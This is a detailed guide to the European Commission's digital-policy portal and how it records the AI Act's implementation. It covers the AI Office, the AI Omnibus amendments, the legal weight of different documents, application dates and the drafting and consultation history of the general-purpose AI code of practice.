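# Shaping Europe's digital future: the European Commission's website on the AI Act and the AI Office

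## What the website is and what it publishes

Shaping Europe's digital future ("the portal") is the website where the European Commission, the executive arm of the European Union, publishes its digital policy. It is also the main official record of how the EU puts its AI Act into practice. The Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's binding law on artificial intelligence. The portal publishes guidelines, codes of practice, consultations, news items and answers to common questions about the Act. The authentic text of the law is in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, according to the portal's *Legal notice*.

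The Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology (DG CONNECT), the Commission's department for digital policy, runs the portal. It also enforces EU rules on online platforms, digital markets and AI, according to the European Commission's *Communications Networks, Content and Technology* page. The portal is therefore a regulator's account of its own work, and readers have to look elsewhere for most criticism of it.

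The portal replaced DG CONNECT's earlier site, Digital Single Market, which was still online on 11 January 2021, when the Portuguese web archive Arquivo.pt stored a copy of its legal notice. Neither site's notice gives the date of the change. The two notices are otherwise much alike, with almost identical disclaimers and the same communication unit in charge of newsletters. The Commission asked people who reused the old site's material in print to credit "Digital Single Market, European Commission", so older citations under that name refer to the same publisher.

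Every page is available in all 24 official EU languages. Commission linguists translate the landing page of each policy area, and the other pages are machine-translated. Anyone who needs the exact wording of a news item or an FAQ answer should check the translation against the English page.

### The AI Act and the AI Office

The Act sorts AI systems by risk, and the European Commission's main AI Act page describes four levels. The highest level covers nine banned practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and, since 2 December 2026, AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The second level covers high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides who gets a loan. Before selling these systems, providers will have to meet requirements on risk assessment,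 data quality, logging, documentation, human oversight and robustness. The AI Omnibus, an amending regulation of July 2026, postponed those rules to December 2027 or August 2028. The third level covers systems that require disclosure. People should know when they are talking to a chatbot, and deepfakes need a visible label. The Act sets no rules for the fourth level, minimal risk, which includes spam filters, AI in video games and the vast majority of AI systems now in use in the EU.

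Separate rules apply to general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many different systems by companies. All providers of these models must meet transparency and copyright requirements, including publishing a summary of their training data. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic risk". The European Commission's FAQ on GPAI models explains this as the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time, or from others with an equivalent impact, so the threshold changes as the technology does. These rules have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026.

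The AI Office, a part of DG CONNECT, is responsible for that enforcement. The Commission launched it in June 2024, and a year later it had more than 100 staff, according to data.europa.eu's *The European AI Office*. The European Commission's *European AI Office* page now gives the number as more than 125. They work in six units: Excellence in AI and Robotics, Regulation and Compliance, AI Safety, AI Innovation and Policy Coordination, AI for Societal Good, and AI in Health and Life Science. The Office also has one adviser for science and another for international affairs. Judging by their names, only two of the units deal mainly with rules and risks, which helps explain why the portal mixes compliance documents with so much promotion of European AI. The Office can request technical documentation from GPAI providers, evaluate their models, require corrective measures and impose fines.

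The original Act let the Office supervise AI systems built on a GPAI model from the same provider. The AI Omnibus, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), extended that role. The Office alone now supervises such systems, including those where the model comes from another company in the same group, with exceptions such as systems in regulated products and in critical infrastructure. The Office also supervises AI systems that form part of the largest online platforms and search engines.

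Three advisory bodies each have their own page on the portal. The AI Board, made up of representatives of the member states, coordinates national authorities and advises on AI policy. The Scientific Panel is a group of independent experts that connects the AI Office with the research community. In the Advisory Forum, companies, start-ups, academics, think tanks and civil society groups advise the Commission and the Board.

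### What sits where in the menu

The portal's menu has nine entries: Home, Policies, Activities, News, Library, Funding, Calendar, Consultations and AI Office. Someone following the AI Act can mostly skip Home, Activities and Funding.

**Policies** holds standing pages, which the Commission updates as the law changes. The AI Act page is the best place to start. It lists the prohibitions and application dates, and links to the main guidelines and codes and to pages about enforcement, technical standards, a whistleblower tool and a complaints tool.

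**News** items each have a publication date at the top and a "last update" date at the bottom. A typical one is the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*, published on 20 November 2026, four days after the meeting. The Forum elected two co-chairs, one for its commercial and one for its non-commercial members, adopted its rules of procedure, and discussed AI companions and AI agents, on which the AI Office may want its advice. Much of this is hard to find elsewhere, but the item prints one co-chair's surnames in two different orders, which suggests that it was checked less carefully than a legal text would be.

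The documents are in the **Library**, usually as downloads. They include the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations*, which explain the disclosure duties in Article 50 of the Act to authorities and companies. The Library also holds drafts. *Draft guidance on the implementation of the EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689)* (2026), from the testing and certification organisation NSF, sent readers there for a draft of these guidelines, which the Commission had posted on 8 May 2026. The draft and the adopted text have almost the same title, so it is easy to download the wrong one through a search engine.

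**Consultations** lists the Commission's requests for comment. In June 2025, for example, the Commission opened one on how to classify AI systems as high-risk. **Calendar** lists meetings and webinars, such as a February 2025 webinar on AI literacy under the AI Pact, a voluntary scheme that helps companies prepare for the Act.

**AI Office** is a shortcut to a page in the Policies section. The page describes the Office's structure, tasks and recruitment, but is less useful as a guide to the law. Its entry on the AI Omnibus stops at the political agreement of 7 May 2026, although the regulation entered into force on 27 July.

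The FAQ pages have no menu entry, so readers must find them through search or a link from another page. They are often the plainest explanations on the portal, but they can become outdated. In a 2025 copy of the GPAI FAQ, the AI Office still promises further clarification of what counts as a GPAI model. The Commission published guidelines on the scope of the GPAI rules in July 2025.

Readers can subscribe to updates instead of checking each part of the menu. The European Commission's *Newsletters* page offers a daily bulletin, a weekly bulletin, and notifications by topic that cover news, events, consultations, publications and funding.

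### The other official sites

The portal holds only part of the record; the law itself is on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of legal texts, which also hosts the electronic Official Journal. Each entry shows whether an act is in force and when and in which languages it was published, and gives a permanent identifier that is safer to cite than a web address. EUR-Lex lists the original AI Act and the AI Omnibus as separate documents.

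The press corner is the Commission's site for press releases, official statements and question-and-answer pages. It is most useful for the Act's early history. The portal's GPAI FAQ, for instance, links to a question-and-answer page there from 2021, when the Commission proposed the Act, and to a statement from 2023. The Commission often announces a major step in both a press release there and a news item on the portal, and the two can differ in detail.

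The AI Act Single Information Platform is usually a better starting point than the portal for a company that wants to know its obligations. The Commission opened it in October 2025 (European Commission, *Commission launches AI Act Service Desk and Single Information Platform*, 2025). The platform has its own FAQs, material from the member states, and an "AI Act Explorer" for browsing the Act by chapter, annex and recital. A questionnaire helps companies work out which duties apply to them, though the European Commission's *EU AI Act Compliance Checker* page describes it as a beta version. The Service Desk team handles the platform's question form and works closely with the AI Office.

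The platform's FAQs sometimes include details that the portal's pages omit. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* explains that providers must notify the Commission once they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. It adds that most of the relevant providers have signed the GPAI code of practice, a voluntary text that companies can follow to show that they comply. The portal's main AI Act page mentions neither point. There are two sets of official FAQs, so a careful reader has to check both.

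Three more sites hold smaller pieces:

- **EUSurvey** is the Commission's tool for online questionnaires. Consultation pages on the portal often link to a form there. Since the form normally closes with the consultation, EUSurvey is a poor place to look for results.
- **Futurium** is a discussion site. It hosts the Apply AI Alliance, a forum in which the Commission, companies, researchers and public bodies discuss the use of AI. The European Commission's news feed there includes items from other departments, such as a call for experts on AI contracts from the justice department. It is useful for background and carries no legal weight.
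- **The Publications Office** is the EU's official publisher. It produces the Official Journal, runs EUR-Lex and data.europa.eu, and keeps a catalogue of EU reports and studies.

### What the law obliges the Commission to publish

Much of this output is voluntary, but the Act requires some of it. The table lists the main duties to publish guidance, codes, lists and decisions, and shows how the AI Omnibus changed them. An unofficial redline by the law firm Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), marks the amendments in the text of the Act.

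| Provision | Duty | Effect of the AI Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Article 96(1) | The Commission must develop guidelines on applying the Act | Adds the duties of deployers (organisations that use AI systems) and the overlap with product safety law |
| Article 56 | The AI Office must encourage and facilitate codes of practice for GPAI models | The Commission must publish its assessment of whether a code is adequate, and can no longer approve one by implementing act |
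| Article 50(7) | The Commission must encourage and facilitate codes on labelling AI-generated content | Moves this task from the AI Office to the Commission |
| Article 52(6) | The Commission must ensure that an up-to-date list of GPAI models with systemic risk is public | None |
| Article 62(3)(b) | The AI Office must develop and maintain a single information platform | None, but a new Article 4(2) obliges the Commission to publish examples of AI literacy measures there |
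| Article 72(3) | The Commission must adopt guidance on monitoring high-risk systems after sale, with a template, by 2 September 2027 | Replaces a duty to adopt a binding template |
| Article 75d(4) | The AI Office must publish its decisions on commitments, non-compliance and fines for the AI systems it supervises | New |

None of these provisions names the portal. The only website they mention is the information platform, and *Get your AI Act together*, by the law firm Reed Smith, quotes the duty to provide it. The Commission opened the platform before Article 62 began to apply in August 2026, as *EU Commission advances AI Act rollout with new Service Desk*, by the law firm RPC, notes. The Commission is therefore free to decide where most of its other documents appear, and a document missing from the portal may still exist.

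The duties are also fairly loose. Article 96 requires the Commission to "develop" guidelines on a list of subjects, but it sets a deadline for only one, the guidelines on product safety law, which are due by 1 August 2027. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 96* prints the old and new wording together.

Before the AI Omnibus changed Article 56, the Commission could approve a code of practice through an implementing act, a binding legal measure, and so give it general validity across the EU. EU lawmakers removed that power because the codes have limited legal effect and following one creates no presumption that a company complies with the law. Readers can now find a code's official standing in the Commission's published assessment of its adequacy.

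Article 52(6), which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 52*, makes the list of models subject to the protection of intellectual property and trade secrets, so the Commission has some room to leave details out. The new duty in Article 75d(4) is firmer, because the AI Office must name the parties and give the main content of each decision, including any penalty. But it covers only the AI systems that the Office supervises under Article 75. Other articles of the Act cover decisions against providers of GPAI models as such.

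## Finding the current document and judging its legal weight

Search engines often lead to a PDF or an old news item with no sign that the Commission has since replaced it. Starting from a standing policy page and working towards the law is safer. The guidelines on the transparency duties in Article 50 of the AI Act are a good test case.

1. Open the policy page. Here it is the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*, which summarises the duties and links to the current text.
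2. Follow that link to the document's own page, the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), which has the downloads.
3. Read the page type and the dates. This page has the label "Policy and legislation" and a publication date of 20 July 2026 at the top, and a "last update" of 5 November 2026 at the bottom. The second date shows that someone changed the page, but not what they changed.
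4. Open the download and look for a number and a status on the title page. Commission documents have numbers such as C(2026) 5054 final. Words such as "draft" or "approval of the content" mean that another version should follow.
5. Check anything that matters legally, such as a date, a duty or a definition, against the Official Journal.

The page type does not reliably indicate a document's status, because the Commission uses "Policy and legislation" for guidelines, which are not legislation, and also for drafts. The European Commission's *Draft of the guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations* (2026) and *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) both have this label, so the reader has to notice the word "draft" in the title. The transparency draft was still online on 28 July, eight days after the final version appeared.

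### The legal notice and translations

The European Commission accepts no responsibility for the information on the portal. It warns in its legal notice, *Disclaimer*, that the content may not be comprehensive, complete, accurate or up to date, and that none of it is legal advice. It also cannot guarantee that an online document exactly reproduces the officially adopted text. To be sure of that text, readers need the Official Journal, whose electronic edition has been authentic since 1 July 2013. The notice itself may not have been updated recently, as its copyright line ends in 2023.

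Most EU-owned content is under the Creative Commons licence CC BY 4.0, so anyone may copy and adapt it if they give credit and indicate their changes. An online credit should include the title, the European Union as the author and the address of the page. The licence does not cover logos, trade marks or other people's photographs and texts.

Translated pages need more care because most come from eTranslation, the European Commission's machine translation tool. According to the Commission's *Use of machine translation on Europa*, no human checks the output, its accuracy varies between texts and languages, and images and files may stay untranslated. The Commission also tells readers not to use the tool for EU legislation. Sometimes a page mixes languages. For example, a copy of the Commission's AI Office page, stored in May 2026 from a Slovenian address, has Slovenian headings but its main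 text is in English.

Anyone who wants to quote a page in another language should therefore look for an official version first. EUR-Lex has authentic versions of the Act in all 24 official EU languages. The Commission usually adds its own translations to the downloads for guidelines, although the transparency guidelines page, last updated on 5 November, has them in 23 languages, without Romanian. FAQ answers and news items generally have no official translation, so anyone who quotes a machine translation of them should say so.

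### Which documents bind

A document's official appearance is a poor guide to its legal force. For example, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, which the EU's Publications Office released in October 2026, is a commissioned study of Commitment 8 of that code. Commitment 8 requires providers to allocate four responsibilities for managing systemic risk within the company (oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance), give the people who hold them enough resources, and promote a healthy risk culture.

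The study interprets the commitment much as a court would interpret a law, from its wording, context and purpose. It then draws on practice in other safety-critical industries and ends with recommendations and a checklist. The study is not binding, and the code it examines is voluntary, but a company could easily mistake it for an official ruling because the catalogue lists DG CONNECT as the author.

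The table ranks the main kinds of document, from the most binding to the least.

| Kind of document | Example | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | The AI Omnibus | Binding and directly applicable in every member state |
| Delegated or implementing act | Rules on the Scientific Panel, under Article 68 | Binding, within the limits that the Act sets |
| Template | The form for summarising a GPAI model's training data | Depends on the Act, which requires providers to use this one |
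| Guidelines | The transparency guidelines | Not binding, but authorities use them |
| Code of practice | The GPAI code | Voluntary; one way to show compliance |
| FAQ | The portal's FAQ on GPAI models | None |
| News item | The report on the Advisory Forum's second meeting | None |
| Commissioned study | The study of Commitment 8 | None |

Delegated and implementing acts are binding measures that the Commission adopts under powers in the Act. Delegated acts supplement or amend the law, so the European Parliament and the Council, which represents member state governments, can each block one. They have three months to object and can extend that by another three. Implementing acts settle practical details. *Secondary Legislation / Implementing Acts*, a Portuguese government page, lists several that the Commission must adopt, including rules for regulatory sandboxes (supervised test environments)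 and the procedure for fining GPAI providers. The list is partly out of date because it still includes the power to approve a GPAI code, which the AI Omnibus removed.

National authorities can confuse delegated acts with implementing acts. The AI Omnibus lets the Commission limit some of the Act's requirements where product safety law already gives equivalent protection. AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, describes this in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* as a power to adopt implementing acts. The regulation instead provides for delegated acts, which Parliament and the Council can veto.

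The GPAI code has less legal weight than harmonised standards, which are technical standards published in the Official Journal. Only harmonised standards give a company the legal presumption that it complies. The Commission's description of the code may suggest otherwise. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline from its research service, reports that the Commission presents the code as a practical tool comparable to harmonised standards.

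Even so, staying outside a code can mean extra work. The European Commission expects companies that do not follow the separate code on AI-generated content to show that they mark and label such content in other, equally adequate ways.

Guidelines have more influence than their legal status implies. For example, CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* notes that the Commission's guidelines on GPAI models will guide its enforcement. Under Article 99 of the Act, member states must also take the guidelines into account when they set and enforce penalties. A company that ignores them may be right about the law, but it should expect to have to defend its position to a regulator.

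The courts are free to disagree with the Commission. On the portal, the European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) describes the guidelines as non-binding and leaves authoritative interpretation to the Court of Justice of the EU. The Commission may revise them after future rulings, according to BioDiritto's *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), an entry in a university's legal database. In competition law, where the Commission has issued guidelines for decades, the Court has held that they do not bind national courts but do limit the Commission's own discretion. A company can therefore rely on guidelines more safely in a dispute with the Commission than in a dispute with anyone else.

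### Approved but not formally adopted

The Commission sometimes publishes guidelines before it has formally adopted them. The first bans in the AI Act took effect on 2 February 2025, and two days later the Commission approved the content of its guidelines on them. The European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2025), C(2025) 884 final, explains that companies needed clarity at once, but translation would take time. The Commission would formally adopt the guidelines when all the language versions were ready, and they would be applicable "only from that moment".

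The Commission adopted the guidelines almost six months later. BioDiritto dates the adoption to July 2025, and *Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, states that the guidelines have been available in all official languages since 29 July 2025. The adoption is hard to discover from the portal. In a copy from June 2026, the guidelines page gives no adoption date, still has its original publication date of 4 February 2025, and lists the approval document before all 24 language versions.

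Older commentary can also be out of date. A page by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), written the day after the approval, still described the guidelines as not formally adopted when a web archive or search service stored it in August 2026.

The Commission used the same procedure for the transparency guidelines. On 20 July 2026, less than two weeks before the duties began to apply, it approved a draft in C(2026) 5054 final, the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026). Formal adoption was again to wait for the translations. But on the guidelines page, as stored on 26 August, the Commission described them as "adopted". On the portal, "adopted" seems to cover approval as well, so anyone citing the guidelines should go by the title page of the download. Romanian is missing from the list and the page gives no adoption date, so it is unclear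 from the portal whether formal adoption has taken place.

Because the guidelines are not binding even after adoption, this is mainly a question of accurate citation. A bigger problem is that the law can change without the guidelines being updated. Latvijas Banka, the Latvian central bank, points out in its *Guidelines for the application of the requirements of the Artificial Intelligence Act* that the February 2025 guidelines do not cover the bans that the AI Omnibus added. The portal's own page would benefit from a similar note.

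### A worked example: when do the high-risk rules apply?

This question has had several answers, and most of them are still online. The Act divides high-risk systems into two groups. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as recruitment, education and border control. Annex I covers AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as lifts and toys.

| Group | Original date | Date under the AI Omnibus | Delay |
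|---|---|---|---|
| Annex III: sensitive uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| Annex I: regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

The procedure starts with the European Commission's AI Act page. In the copy stored on 21 September 2026, the paragraph on high-risk systems gives only one date, 2 December 2027. That date is wrong by eight months for AI safety components of products, such as those in robot-assisted surgery, which are included in the list just above the paragraph. The timeline further down the page gives both this date and the correct one, and attributes them to a "political agreement". Such an agreement is not yet law, so the next step is to find the regulation.

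The AI Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), by the European Parliament and Council of the European Union, is in force, according to its EUR-Lex entry. The entry dates the document 8 July 2026, the day it was signed. The version in the Official Journal of the European Union gives the publication date, 24 July. The regulation took effect three days later, on 27 July.

The new dates are in its amendment to Article 113 of the Act. The signed text, the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also contains two complications that a short summary will usually omit:

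- Systems already on the market before the relevant date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly from that date on. For systems intended for public authorities, however, providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.
- AI in machinery follows a separate route. The Commission must write the requirements into the EU's machinery law through delegated acts, which are to apply by 2 August 2028.

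Even authentic texts can mislead readers about when the rules apply. The original Act in the Official Journal still has the old dates, because the EU publishes amendments separately. The first recital of the AI Omnibus says that all the rules will apply by 2 August 2027, but it describes the position before the change. Recitals are introductory paragraphs that explain a law, while the binding rules are in the articles.

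EUR-Lex also offers consolidated versions, which merge a law with its amendments. They are the easiest to read but have no legal effect. Each covers the law only up to the date at the end of its number, so a consolidated AI Act whose number ends in 20240712 predates the AI Omnibus.

Older pages are wrong in different ways, depending on their age. In February 2025, BusinessWorld's *EU lays out guidelines on misuse of AI by employers* reported that the Act would be "fully applicable" on 2 August 2026. This was already a simplification, because the rules for regulated products were due a year later. Pages from the months after November 2025 may instead describe the Commission's original proposal for the AI Omnibus, which had no firm start date. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the rules would have applied six or 12 months after a Commission decision confirming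 that standards and compliance tools were available. Parliament and the Council rejected that and chose fixed dates, so a page that still ties the start to the standards is describing the rejected proposal.

### Stale and conflicting statements

Readers can spot some errors from the page alone. The 21 September copy of the Commission's AI Act page still states that the transparency rules "will come into effect in August 2026", seven weeks after they did. Further down, the same page gives 2 August 2026 as the date the Act becomes applicable. The wrong tense does little harm, but it shows that nobody had reviewed the paragraph since the summer.

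The paragraph also omits an exception. Providers of systems already on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content. The European Commission (2026) included that later date in its press release on the guidelines, which was more complete here than the standing page.

Other errors show up only when sources are compared. The AI Office page, as stored on 21 May 2026, lists more than 125 staff. By 9 June, Pisonero Hernández had reported a higher number in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. It came from a written answer to a member of the European Parliament, in which Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, put the staff at more than 140, with over 40 in the AI safety unit. Strictly, both statements can be true, since 140 is more than 125. But the answer is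 the better source, because it comes from the responsible commissioner and replies to a direct question about the Office's capacity. The portal's number is undated and could be months older than the rest of the page.

Conflicts can also come from different ways of counting. The Commission's AI Act page lists nine banned practices, while Bundesnetzagentur lists only the eight original ones. The AI Omnibus added two points to Article 5, one on non-consensual sexual images and one on child sexual abuse material. The Commission counts these as a single ban, although Article 5 itself now has ten points.

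The timeline from Parliament's research service, updated on 21 October 2026, wrongly dates the Council and Parliament's adoption of the AI Omnibus to 29 May. According to the regulation itself, Parliament voted on 16 June and the Council made its decision on 29 June. The timeline's application dates do match the law, so it remains a useful summary of those.

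## Following a text from consultation to final version

The portal keeps many earlier drafts online, so a reader can often see how a text changed and how many people commented on it. The GPAI code of practice is the best example, because it went through three public drafts in less than a year.

The European Commission has two pages with almost the same title on the code of practice for general-purpose AI. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* has the final text. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explained the drafting while it was under way, and a copy of that page from 29 March 2025 has a timeline with links to all three drafts.

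| Date | Step | Response | Final text then expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 July 2024 | Consultation and call for participants | 427 submissions, almost 1,000 applicants | April 2025 |
| 30 September 2024 | Opening plenary | Nearly 1,000 attendees | April 2025 |
| 14 November 2024 | First draft | 354 written submissions | May 2025 |
| 19 December 2024 | Second draft | 336 written submissions | No date on the draft's page |
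| 11 March 2025 | Third draft | No separate figure | May 2025 |
| 10 July 2025 | Final text | Over 1,600 written submissions in total | |

The process began with two invitations. In *Commission launches consultation on the Code of Practice for general-purpose Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the European Commission opened a consultation to companies, civil society, rightsholders and academics. On the same day, the European Commission (2024) asked organisations and experts to apply by 25 August to take part in the drafting. The second invitation mattered more in the long run, because the chairs asked only registered participants and observers for written comments on the drafts.

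Almost 1,000 organisations and individuals applied, according to the European Commission's *Industry, academia and civil society contribute to the work* (2024). They could join any of four working groups on transparency and copyright, the assessment of systemic risk, technical ways to reduce it, and company governance. Thirteen independent experts, among them the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the former MEP Marietje Schaake, led the groups and wrote the code.

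The target date slipped more than once. The Commission first expected to finish by April 2025 and later by May. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gives the legal deadline as 2 May, although the first draft gives 1 May. The third draft was due in the week of 17 February, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024), but came out about three weeks later. The final text came out almost ten weeks after the legal deadline and 23 days before the rules it was meant to explain began to apply.

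News of the code's last delay came from several sources. At the end of March, the code's own timeline listed only "From May 2025". At the end of April, Kroet (2025) reported in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* that the Commission would not comment on whether it would meet the May deadline. A consultation on a different text, the GPAI guidelines, gave May or June as the new date for both documents. The AI Office had meanwhile emailed participants that the code would be ready "ahead of August 2025". It therefore helps to check related consultations and the trade press for news of a delay, as well as the text's own page.

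The totals are also uncertain. The press release for the final text, the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), reports contributions from over 1,000 stakeholders. The AI Office's closing message to participants, which the picture agencies' association CEPIC reproduced in its *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, gives the number as more than 1,400. Both figures date from the publication of the code. It is unclear whether the 1,600 submissions include responses to the original consultation. If they do, the third draft received about 500 submissions; if they cover only comments on the drafts, it received more than 900.

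### The final text and its endorsement

The final code has three separately written chapters. *Transparency* includes a form that providers use to document their models, and *Copyright* helps them set up the copyright policy that the Act requires. These two chapters are for all GPAI providers. *Safety and Security* describes how to assess and reduce systemic risk, and is only for the few providers whose models carry that risk.

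The Commission and the AI Board then confirmed that the code was an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. The code's page reports this but gives no date. *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice*, a blog post by Partnership on AI, a non-profit that took part in the drafting, places it in the week before the rules began to apply on 2 August 2025.

The portal's Q&A on the code is a poor source for this step. The "last update" at the bottom is dated 20 July 2026, and the page now includes an answer about a newer code, but it still describes the assessment as yet to come after publication and says details on how to sign will follow "soon". A reader who relied on that date would conclude that the code was still awaiting approval a year after it was published.

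### Comparing the drafts

The easiest change to follow in the rules on systemic risk concerns key performance indicators (KPIs), measurable evidence that a company is doing what it has promised. The drafters intended KPIs to apply throughout the code but had particular plans for them in the part that became *Safety and Security*.

- **November 2024.** The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), of which the Dutch Senate keeps a copy, planned a "descending hierarchy of Measures, Sub-Measures and KPIs". Most KPIs were still missing, but the chairs wrote that this was "not a final decision". For severe risks they suggested "a multitude of KPIs".
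- **December 2024.** The second draft included "preliminary examples" of them.
- **March 2025.** The third draft "does not include KPIs", and the chairs warned readers not to expect any in the final version. They had "sharpened the reporting Commitments" instead.

This changed how the code would work. The AI Office could have checked a company against KPIs set in advance, but with reporting it depends more on the company's own description of what it has done. The first draft also suggested "if-then" requirements, under which a model with a certain dangerous capability would need certain safeguards, with KPIs to guide them. The matching passage in the third draft provides only for stricter measures at higher levels of risk.

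The drafts are much less helpful on why the KPIs were dropped. In the opening pages of the third draft, the chairs explain that they focused on streamlining, clarifying and simplifying the text after feedback. They do not say who objected to KPIs or which objection persuaded them. A reasonable argument for dropping them is that a fixed indicator can go out of date quickly in a field like this, but that argument does not appear in the drafts.

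Smaller edits can also matter. In the first draft the code "serves as a bridge" until there are harmonised standards, while in the third it "may serve as a bridge". A person reading the drafts weeks apart would probably miss this change, but software that compares documents will find it in seconds.

Such software is less useful when the drafters reorganise the text. The first draft had 22 measures. The third had 18 commitments, two for all providers and 16 for providers of models with systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). The subject of Measure 15 in the first draft, "Systemic risk ownership", is now in Commitment 8 of the final chapter. Searching by subject therefore works better than searching by number.

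Campaigners often compare versions soon after a draft appears. In *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), the Center for Democracy and Technology pointed out that the third draft had put discrimination and privacy risks on an optional list, although the Act's recitals mention both. Such commentary is partisan, but it helps readers find the pages to compare.

### What a summary of results can show

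At the opening plenary, the AI Office presented first results from the consultation and promised to publish them in the autumn, according to the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). CEPIC (2024), which attended, reported that industry sent 32% of the 427 responses, rightsholders 25%, civil society 16% and academia 13%. At least half of the respondents were start-ups or organisations with fewer than 49 employees.

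These percentages count replies, so a trade association with hundreds of members has the same weight as a single academic. They also don't show how few of the companies the code was written for took part. DG CONNECT identified only 22 documents from GPAI providers.

The options that people chose are just as easy to misread without the survey question. CEPIC lists "use of publicly available content scraped from the internet" among the measures with 70% to 80% support. The European AI Office's slides, *Template for summary of training data* (2025), show that the survey asked which sources of data a provider should have to disclose in its public summary. Most respondents probably wanted companies to disclose scraping, whatever they thought of the practice. Broad approval of scraping itself would be odd in a survey where a quarter of the respondents were rightsholders.

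The same slides show what a good summary can do. They set out the dispute over training data quite fairly:

- Providers opposed disclosing individual works, web addresses or the exact mix of their data.
- Rightsholders and NGOs wanted a list of every work used.
- The AI Office proposed something in between, which it described as revealing "the ingredients but not the secret recipe". Providers would list the top 10% of the internet domains they had scraped for each type of data. Smaller companies would list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever was lower, unless their model carried systemic risk.

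This shows that neither side got what it wanted. But the slides do not explain why the threshold was 10% instead of 5% or 50%, or how much weight the Office gave each group's arguments, which is the most important information for judging whether lobbying worked.

A published analysis of a consultation can also come too late for readers to use it to influence the final text. The AI Office hired the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, to analyse the consultation on banned practices and the definition of AI. The report, CEPS (2025), covers answers to 88 questions. IDPC's *European Commission releases analysis of stakeholder feedback on AI definitions* (2025), a notice from Malta's data protection authority, reports that 47.2% of the nearly 400 replies came from industry and 5.74% from citizens. The notice is dated 14 May 2025, more than three months after the Commission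 approved the guidelines on banned practices. By then, the report could only help explain the guidelines.

### Were the individual responses published?

The Commission apparently has not published the consultation contributions as a full set. According to the survey form, all contributions "may be made publicly available", but two researchers who wanted to read them had to file formal requests for access to documents.

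*All responses to the consultation on Trustworthy General-Purpose AI* is Veale's January 2025 request for every response to the consultation. After correspondence about his postal address and whether someone living outside the EU could apply, he narrowed the request to 15 documents. DG CONNECT sent them without the Word files that respondents had attached. He complained that in many cases those files were the whole response, and in September he asked for a review. A follow-up case was still overdue in late December.

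In *Consultation on 'Trustworthy General-Purpose AI'*, Gorwa limited his request to the 22 documents from model providers and received two batches of attachments long after the deadline. Both exchanges are on AsktheEU, a public website for such requests that is worth searching before filing a new one.

Some respondents publish their own answers. COMMUNIA, an association that campaigns for the public domain, published a complete copy of its form, including the questions, as *Multi-stakeholder Consultation FUTURE-PROOF AI ACT* (2024). But a collection of such copies would mostly represent organisations that wanted their answers read.

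### The dispute over access

Critics of the code argued that large AI companies had the most influence on it. The main source is Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation with the German group LobbyControl, based on interviews and lobbying papers. Kroet reported that the two groups found that model providers had their own workshops with the chairs, and that 15 US technology companies took part, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI. Civil society groups, publishers and small companies were mostly limited to upvoting questions in an online tool during large meetings.

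Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, denied any "structural favouring" and told Kroet that all participants could engage "through the same channels". The portal's pages contradict the second claim. The call for participants had announced separate provider workshops from the start, besides the plenary, because providers were the "main addressees" of the code.

That is a better defence than Regnier's. The code describes what providers should do, so the drafters needed to know what was practical, and the Commission had been open about the arrangement. But the AI Office promised minutes of the workshops only to participants in the plenary, so outsiders could not compare what the companies asked for with what changed in the next draft.

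The chairs do not seem to have answered the investigation directly. In the third draft, several weeks before the investigation came out, they had written that they wanted the process to be as transparent and accessible as possible. They also planned extra workshops for civil society and for companies that build on other companies' models. This suggests they saw a gap, though by then only one round of drafting was left.

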